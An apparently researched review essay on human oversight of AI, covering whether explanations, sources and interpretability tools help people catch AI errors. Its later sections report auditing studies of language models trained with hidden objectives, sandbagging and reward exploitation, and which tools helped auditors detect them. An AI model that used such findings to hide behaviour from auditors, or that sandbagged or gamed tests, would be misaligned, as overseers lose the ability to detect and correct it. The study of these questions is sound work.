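Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effort account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path through the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

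In the first study, highlighting the path reduced overreliance on hard mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no difference on easy mazes, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check the path. This fits the effort account. The researchers had also expected an improvement on medium mazes, but did not find a clear one.

The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". People had to match each word to a step in the maze, which took much more effort. They accepted more wrong answers than people with highlighted paths, and about as many as people with no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers they were shown, about 45 in total.

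In the fourth study, 114 people earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more, but on the scale of the study's statistical model, highlighting the path made more than twice as much difference as the higher pay.

The last study measured how much people valued explanations by letting them choose between full pay with only the AI's answer and lower pay with the answer and an explanation. Participants gave up about 2 cents more per maze for a highlighted path than for written directions.

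These results are good evidence that people respond to effort and reward, but not that explanations make people relax, because none of the explanations detectably increased overreliance. The studies were also designed to keep trust constant, for example by not telling participants how accurate the AI was. This helped isolate the effect of effort, but the studies therefore provide little evidence about whether people check less when they feel safer.

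Mazes are also unusually easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that a path through the maze lets people verify the answer itself, whereas most explanations, such as a model's coefficients, only describe how the model reached its answer. A radiologist who looks only at a highlighted patch to save effort has not verified that the patch is blood.

### When a bonus discourages people from looking

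Higher pay made people more careful in the mazes, but a bonus can also give them a reason not to look closely. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked people to decide on real $10,000 loans using an AI that predicted the risk of default. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* reports 2,512 participants.

In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than those whose pay did not to ask for the prediction. They were also less likely to ask for the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race and gender. In one version of the experiment, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. This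 difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information.

Chan describes the behaviour as consistent with "willful ignorance". Participants who learned that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to overrule its profitable recommendation, so those who wanted the bonus had a reason not to find out. Saving effort does not explain the behaviour well, since an explanation about race takes no more effort to read than one about something arbitrary.

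The two sets of results are compatible. In the mazes, people earned more by finding the AI's mistakes. In the loan experiment, the bonus depended on repayment, so people had no reason to look for discrimination. Higher stakes should therefore restore checking only for errors that affect the reward. A hospital that pays radiologists by the scan, for example, gives them little reason to open an explanation that might slow them down.

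A second experiment suggests that people who weigh an explanation's costs against its benefits can still misjudge the benefits. Participants considered a borrower whom the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made an explanation more useful, because it could show whether the AI had wrongly counted the gap against the borrower. But the amount participants would pay for it fell by 25.6%, and rose only when they were guided through this reasoning.

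### Do empty explanations work?

The idea that people will accept any explanation comes partly from a 1970s experiment at a library photocopier. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people to let someone copy a few pages ahead of them. Without a reason, 60% agreed, compared with 93% when the only reason was that the person had to make copies and 94% when the person was in a rush.

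*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody chose the salad without an explanation, but four out of ten did when given a real explanation, and four out of ten when given an empty one.

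With only ten people in each group, a difference between none and four could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09 on an exact test). The supposedly empty explanation also included a promise that the recommended meal would give "the best result", because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose salad after reading this said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise.

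Other studies go against the idea that explanations reduce checking. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people guessed whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. Half saw plausible explanations unrelated to how the AI had reached its predictions. Fewer people in this group followed the AI, although they reported more trust in it. But the group had been more accurate before seeing any explanations (70% against 63%), so its members may have had better reason to keep their own answers.

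*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. The written directions in the maze studies did not increase overreliance either. People evidently pay some attention to what an explanation contains, so its mere presence is unlikely to be the main reason they miss errors.

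### Overload, persuasion and false understanding

Romeo and Conti report that mental overload is a major cause of automation bias, particularly when outputs are hard to verify. But people who are saving effort would also accept more of these outputs. Higher pay could distinguish between these explanations, because it should improve checking more among people who are saving effort than among people who can't take in the information.

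None of the researchers ran that test where it would be most useful. The maze researchers varied pay for people who got a highlighted path or no explanation, but not for people who got written directions, who were the most likely to be overloaded. The apartment researchers, who blamed overload, paid everyone a flat fee.

Persuasion is harder to separate from saving effort, since people may believe an argument because they have not examined it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier research as showing that people tend to believe plausible long explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. To show that persuasion alone is enough to reduce checking, a study would need evidence that people had read the argument carefully and still accepted it.

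Some evidence suggests that people overrate their understanding. In the diet study, eight out of ten people felt they understood how the app processed their data after reading the empty explanations, compared with two out of ten of those who had read none. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) found in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that explanations containing examples seemed to make a model's predictions easier to understand but were associated with more reliance on wrong advice. Neither study shows that people stopped checking because they thought they understood.

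Explanations can also teach people false things. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The AI always named the right style, but for one group its explanations cited features that did not fit that style. Afterwards, everyone classified more buildings without help and described the three styles in their own words. A language model graded the descriptions.

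| What people had during the task | Accuracy during the task | Accuracy afterwards, without help | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The harm is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. People who had seen wrong explanations were later 9 points less accurate than those who had seen right ones, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.085). The group shown wrong explanations did about as well as people who had seen only the AI's answers, and better than people who had worked without AI. The best evidence of harm is that this group's descriptions of the styles scored lower than those of people who had seen only the answers (p = 0.046).

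Even a small effect of this kind would matter for oversight, because checking more carefully would not correct it. A radiologist who has learned from a tool's explanations to mistake calcium for blood could study every scan closely and still approve incorrect reports.

### What happens when researchers measure checking?

Few studies measure checking directly. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) timed 283 people as they predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and then answered again. They took only about half as long over the second answer when the AI agreed with them.

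The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in the explanation for one student. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% did not choose the wrong option. The researchers concluded that most people had not read the explanation in detail, though they admitted they had hidden the instruction too well. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer about this student, so people had little reason to read on.

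Skimming an explanation can be sensible when the AI agrees with the person. People were right 65.5% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right about 84% of the time. When they disagreed, the AI would be right only about 59% of the time, so an explanation would be more worth reading. But people who skim whenever the AI agrees with them will miss the mistakes they share with it.

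People took about four times as long with a written explanation as with none, partly because they had to read it. Written explanations were also the most persuasive. When the AI disagreed with people who had no experience of AI, a written explanation multiplied the odds that they would switch to the AI's answer by about 6.5, with a margin of error from 2 to 22. These people switched 73% of the time when the AI was wrong and 77% when it was right. They took longer but were hardly any better at telling good advice from bad, which looks more like persuasion than relaxed vigilance.

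Eye tracking can show whether people look at the evidence itself. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays, with help from an AI that was wrong about six of them. Half of the participants could open a card that named a region of the X-ray to inspect and the signs to look for there.

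When the AI's advice was wrong, people with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for people without the card. Those with the card also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds against 4.3) and rejected more of the wrong advice (56.5% against 51.2%). The researchers do not treat the small difference in rejection rates as evidence of better diagnosis.

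This explanation was associated with more checking, but it was designed to encourage checking. The card showed people where to look and gave no argument for the AI's answer, so the result may not apply to ordinary heat maps or written justifications. The researchers also told half of the participants that a mistake could delay treatment. This made no significant difference to where they looked, which seems to be evidence against the effort account. But their answers had no real consequences, and the researchers did not test whether the warning made the task feel more serious.

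*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors treating a mannequin. The doctors looked more at the AI's recommendations when these were unsafe, but not clearly more at its explanations, though the study was too small to rule out a difference. All the doctors had explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations changed how much they checked. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much they looked at them, which is a good reason not to measure checking by asking people about it.

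Two other studies address the question indirectly. Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior* that letting people adjust an AI fact-checker changed where they looked and for how long, but the study tested the controls rather than explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. Explanations may have replaced checking, or people who already trusted the AI may have seen less need for the evidence.

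### Is this risk compensation?

The name is premature because none of these studies shows that explanations made people feel safer and therefore check less. Among these studies, only Han's experiment compares how much people looked at the evidence with and without explanations, and it found that they looked more with them. The maze studies support one part of the theory, that people weigh the effort of checking against its rewards.

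A randomised trial of explanations, like the Munich trial of anti-lock brakes, could test directly for risk compensation if researchers also asked all participants how likely the AI is to be wrong and recorded which evidence they opened. If risk compensation is occurring, people with explanations should think errors less likely and open less of the evidence. Telling everyone the AI's true error rate should then shrink the difference between the groups. If people with explanations open as much evidence as the others and still accept more wrong answers, overload or persuasion would better account for the result.

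## When do explanations help people catch errors?

Explanations helped people find mistakes in mazes but misled them about moles, so a single experiment is weak evidence about explanations in general. Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. In the two that focus on explanations, adding them to an AI's answers made people at most slightly more accurate.

### The average effect is small

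*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combines results from nine of the 393 articles it started with. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles, covering 33 studies. The table shows their estimates of how much explanations improve accuracy, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

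| People with the AI's answer and an explanation, compared with | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| People with only the AI's answer | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the benefit comes from the AI's answer. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, Haag's estimate means that explanations add less than one point.

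The results behind the average also vary widely. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. They counted confidence scores as explanations, although a score gives no reason for an answer. Haag did not, so his second comparison is a better test of explanations.

Even Haag's small estimate may be too high. He rated each study's risk of bias, checking, for example, whether the researchers had described how they assigned people to groups. Explanations improved accuracy by only 0.05 standard deviations (statistically indistinguishable from zero) in the 17 low-risk studies, compared with 0.28 in the four high-risk ones. Leaving out those four reduces the overall estimate to 0.07 (p = 0.06). Haag found no clear difference between types of explanation, such as highlighted features and similar examples.

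*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether a person and an AI together do better than whichever of them is better alone. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, though they did better than the person alone by 0.64. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

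Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight will be hardest where the AI is much more capable than the overseer. But the pair can also do worse than the AI because people reject its right answers, so a lower score does not show that they missed more errors.

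Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* and argue that most gave people no chance to learn. Participants typically completed about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

When people had explanations but no feedback, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, but that estimate rests on only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. No experiment randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Still, people plausibly need to see some explanations turn out wrong before they learn which ones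 to doubt.

### Higher accuracy with no fewer missed errors

None of these averages measures whether explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes. People can become more accurate overall while missing more errors, as the invented reviewer did by accepting more of everything, and a small average gain could easily hide such a change.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues produced a milder version of this. They counted reliance as appropriate when people followed correct advice or overruled wrong advice. Written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one display and 3.8 with another. But people overruled 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

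Raees and Papangelis use a stricter definition, under which people rely appropriately only if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Mishra's experiment gave no sign that explanations helped people do this. Future meta-analyses could test whether explanations help by pooling acceptance rates for right outputs separately from those for wrong outputs, if researchers reported both.

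### Operators who can see a system's reasoning

The most favourable evidence comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in this field test whether operators of automated systems make better decisions when the system is more transparent. A common framework divides transparency into three levels: what the system intends to do, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes transparency as necessary because operators must be able to predict how well a system will perform under different conditions.

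*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarizes earlier studies as showing that transparency typically helps people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, in most studies without slowing their decisions. This is evidence that seeing a system's reasoning does not always make people less selective. But some studies found no benefit, and in others people became more inclined to agree with the system and used it less accurately.

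In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), people used automated advice to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each of a series of missions. A more transparent display helped them decide when to follow the advice, but information about the system's confidence did not. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for another task, where confidence scores significantly improved people's reliance and written explanations did not.

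Transparent displays may work best when they help operators check the advice, as the highlighted paths did in the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues. If a display shows the outcome the system predicts, an operator can compare it with what the mission requires.

There is less research on agent transparency than its long history might suggest. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) found only 17 controlled experiments relevant to safety-critical work. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

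### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The form of an explanation seems to matter for trained overseers too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients, each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4, which gave either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

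Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's mistakes, but their figures do not support this. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, or the same as its first suggestion when it gave a list. It gives ranges because the researchers reported cases with right and wrong explanations separately.

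| Format | Cases the model got right | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only its diagnosis. They did better mainly because they followed more of its right diagnoses and because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. An advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the model's accuracy (p = 0.016), but it shrank to about 4 points and was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which the model did equally well in every format. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most.

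The list was much riskier. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the right one appeared further down, but radiologists still mostly chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything not on it. An interpretability tool with low coverage could have the same effect if it shows overseers several possible faults and they assume there are no others.

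### Sources and contradictions

Explanations may be more useful if they give people something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Everyone saw an AI's answer, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

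| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, measures how well people told right answers from wrong. It is negative in the first two rows because the misleading questions made wrong answers more believable than right ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a good interpretability tool should do.

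Kim and colleagues point out that sources alone are not always the best choice. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people responded in the same way, they would be right about 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with both sources and explanations, but they would also miss more of the AI's errors with both.

Kim and colleagues recorded whether people opened the sources, which is a direct measure of checking. Of the 308 people, 189 never did. When the AI was wrong, people who had opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. Some of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open sources.

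People opened sources slightly less often when they also had an explanation. The rate fell from 28.2% to 25.0% for right answers and from 27.9% to 22.1% for wrong ones. This is consistent with explanations replacing checking, but the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.086). The eye-tracking study of chest X-rays, which used an explanation designed to direct people to the evidence, found the opposite.

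Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered "yes" to the question about Brazil but put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. But the result fits the finding by Park's team that people notice most contradictions.

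Kim's sources were all real and mostly accurate. A language model that cites irrelevant or invented sources could make its answers look more trustworthy without giving people any way to check them.

### Employees who overruled a simple algorithm

More scrutiny does not always lead to better decisions. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees at a large fashion company who decided how many products to send to each shop. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

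For half of the decisions, employees had advice from a simple algorithm that took a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the rest, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as holidays and promotions. Employees overruled the simple algorithm more often, which led to more empty shelves and lower revenue even when the two algorithms performed about equally well.

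DeStefano and colleagues interviewed employees and concluded that many had overestimated their understanding. When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, employees could see which sales figures the recommendation was based on and made up a story about why it must be wrong, which the researchers call "overconfident troubleshooting". Employees could not do this with the machine-learning model, so they tended to accept its advice.

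The study doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, because the two algorithms also used different data and employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the higher acceptance to this knowledge combined with the employees' inability to question the model.

Even so, the employees did the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. They could see how the simple algorithm worked and became more critical of it, but no better at recognising its mistakes. A hospital that judged its radiologists by how often they overruled a model could therefore reward them for rejecting sound reports.

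### Ways to keep reviewers alert

Several measures are meant to make people check more, whatever kind of explanation they see. One is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This worked in the apartment study but showed no clear benefit in the dermatology study. It takes time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task herself. It can also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but made little difference to those who had. A radiologist who has already settled on a diagnosis may resist the AI even when it is right.

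Another measure is to slow people down. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to do this with 199 people: asking them to decide before seeing the AI's advice, making them wait for it, or showing it only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

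Arguments for and against an answer are a gentler way to encourage doubt, but the evidence for them is still weak.

A third approach is to plant known errors and count how many of them people catch. Airports do this with software that adds fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, then tells the screener that the threat was not real. A hospital could similarly insert some reports it knows are wrong.

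An organisation can estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Suppose a radiologist catches 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, and also finds 24 real ones. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 24 / 0.8 = 30 real errors, and she missed six. With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so she could have missed between two and eleven. A hospital would need about 300 planted errors with explanations and 300 without to tell whether explanations had lowered the catch rate from 80% to 70%.

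Planting errors could also make people more alert, because it makes errors more common, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images of bags for target objects. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, but about 30% when only one in a hundred did. Experiments like Kim's, in which half of the answers were wrong, may therefore not predict well how overseers behave when their systems rarely fail. With planted errors, a reviewer also finds out straight away when she has missed one. If Berger's group is right about feedback, that could help her learn which explanations to distrust.

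Planting errors takes up reviewers' time and may lead them to reject more correct outputs, so the hospital should track those rejections too. It must also make sure that no planted report affects a patient's treatment. A good catch rate is reassuring only if the planted errors resemble real ones. If a hospital plants only errors that the heat map exposes, it will not notice if its radiologists stop looking for other kinds.

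### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their outputs correctly, and overrule or stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on an output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias, especially when the system recommends decisions to people.

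The article mentions interpretation tools as an aid to understanding outputs, but not that they could increase overreliance. It also calls for awareness of automation bias without requiring anyone to measure how many errors overseers miss. Awareness alone may not change much, just as the warning about mistakes had no clear effect on where people looked in the chest X-ray study.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule protects people less if both reviewers see the same persuasive explanation.

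## Do specialists who examine AI models trust their tools too much?

Most of the people in these experiments judged one output at a time. Specialists who judge the model itself, such as data scientists and auditors, usually know more about how AI works. That knowledge could make them harder to mislead, but they also depend more on interpretability tools.

### Data scientists who misread their charts

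In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at Microsoft examine a model that predicted which Americans earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Each had one of two standard tools, either SHAP, which scores each input's influence, or a generalised additive model (GAM), a model simple enough that each input's effect can be plotted separately.

The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The model's predictions then spiked at 38, but only 4 of the 11 participants questioned this. One said that the explanation clearly showed the spike, so it "makes sense". Another ran some tests on the data, found that they agreed with SHAP and concluded "All's good!" The tests used the same corrupted data as the model, so they could not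 expose the problem. On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had in mind, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur's team then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident than those with correct charts that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment. Across both groups, about two-thirds gave a rating above neutral. Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% could accurately describe what its scores meant, and about half did not understand them at all.

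MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reported that the tools made people "more gung-ho" about deploying models. The research does not establish that, because everyone had a tool. Many survey participants said they had relied on intuition or on the model's performance figures. If nonsensical charts left the deployment ratings unchanged, the charts may have had little influence on those ratings. Some people did treat the mere existence of the charts as a reason to deploy, but they might have been no more cautious without them.

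### Spotting a defective model

Heat maps might be more useful to someone who is looking for a fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for identifying animals. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

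One of the models relied on the background of the picture instead of the dog. With two kinds of heat map, the median rating fell from 4 for a sound model to 2 for this one. With a third kind, it was 3 for both. According to the abstract, people failed to identify defective models using the maps. That seems too harsh, since most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture. But they rejected this model less firmly than models with other faults. For example, they gave models trained on wrongly labelled pictures a median rating of 1 or 2, mainly because of the models' predictions.

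In a larger experiment, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, could detect a model's reliance on a spurious signal. Some of them saw no explanations. A spurious signal is a feature that happens to predict the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray when most of that hospital's patients have the disease being diagnosed.

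The researchers told some participants about possible spurious signals. None of the three kinds of explanation helped participants who were not told. Only one kind helped those who were, and only when the signal was easy to see. That kind of explanation measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, so the user has to suspect the right concept.

Heat maps have a related weakness. They can highlight a hospital tag only on X-rays that have one. On other X-rays, a faulty model's heat maps may look much like a sound model's, so an auditor who sees only those could easily conclude that nothing is wrong.

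### Searching language models for hidden behaviour

Researchers test auditors of language models by training a model to misbehave in secret and asking the auditors to find out how. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it. Four teams are too few to show whether success depended on interpretability tools.

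Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a team with 160 person-hours judged only one of five models correctly, mainly because it relied too much on the models' written answers and found the results of its tool for reading their internals hard to trust.

Sheshadri's team replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, so they could repeat the search thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent could chat with a model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

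The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool used another AI to write varied opening texts for the model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. The tools that read or altered the model's internals had mixed effects. The table shows the average change in success rate across five such tools, in percentage points.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Weaker training to hide it | Stronger training to hide it |
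|---|---|---|
| From documents describing the behaviour | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From examples of the behaviour | About 0 | −3.8 |

The tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. Much of the harm in the last column may come from one tool, honesty steering, which alters a model's activations to make its answers more honest. It often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. With this tool, the agent's overall success rate was 22.3%, about 13 points lower than with chat alone. A shortfall of that size in one of five tools lowers their average by about 2.6 points.

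Other tools sometimes gave the agent a useful hint. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into features that people can label. On one model secretly biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with this tool and 1 of 16 without it. On another model, the features pointed to programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. It did not discover that the model was writing programs that only produced the expected test answers.

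Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied accidental behaviours. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model misdescribed what a piece of code did. When the researchers renamed two values in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. It had apparently been relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

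Karvonen's team asked AI agents to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, and others could also use one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved the predictions, even after another AI had spent a night trying to find better ways to use them. The tools' results did change the agents' answers, but they left out the relevant information or misled the agents often enough to offset the cases in which they helped.

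### Do tools replace other checks?

None of these studies measured whether human specialists neglected other checks because they had an interpretability tool. The closest measurement comes from *AuditBench*, but it concerns an AI agent and a tool that does not read a model's internals.

In some runs, the agent could read summaries of 50 test conversations that Petri, an automated auditing system, had already held with the model. When it read them, it probed the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its probes to test ideas from the summaries. Reading did not directly count toward the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), which covered only what the agent wrote.

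The overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behaviour. With the summaries, the agent more often caught models that agreed with users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but less often caught models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). The summaries exposed some faults but drew the agent away from questions that would have exposed others.

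An AI agent asking fewer questions is not evidence that people would do the same, let alone that they would do so because they felt safer. But Sheshadri and colleagues suggest using such agents to audit new models before deployment, where the agents' own habits would matter. Researchers could take the same measurement with human auditors by giving some of them a tool and counting how often each auditor tested the model independently.

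The closest evidence on human overseers comes from software developers who supervise AI agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of these developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most were experienced programmers, and nearly all used agents several times a week.

Many of these developers drew up a plan with the agent before it started work, then assumed the agent had followed it. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed code and summaries for anything that looked odd. With unfamiliar material, they tended to defer to the agent. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line but didn't know Go well enough for the review to be useful, and said, "I'm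 not a judge of Go, but it works."

Developers rarely read reasoning traces, and most never looked at them unprompted. One liked having the trace available ("It's there, which I love") but did not read it line by line. If that attitude is common, a trace could reassure people who have not read it, and improving its contents would not help them.

Some of the shortcuts were sensible. Developers checked more closely when they were adding to an existing system than when they were building a prototype, and one approved every line of code for serious projects. They also mostly gave agents small tasks, which made a quick review less risky.

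The interviews can't show that plans or traces made developers check less. Developers said that agents produced a lot of code and that other people's code was hard to read, so they might have skimmed the agents' code anyway. Dhanorkar and colleagues also relied on developers' accounts of their work, without observing it or counting the errors developers missed.

### Does seeing a model's internals make people feel safer?

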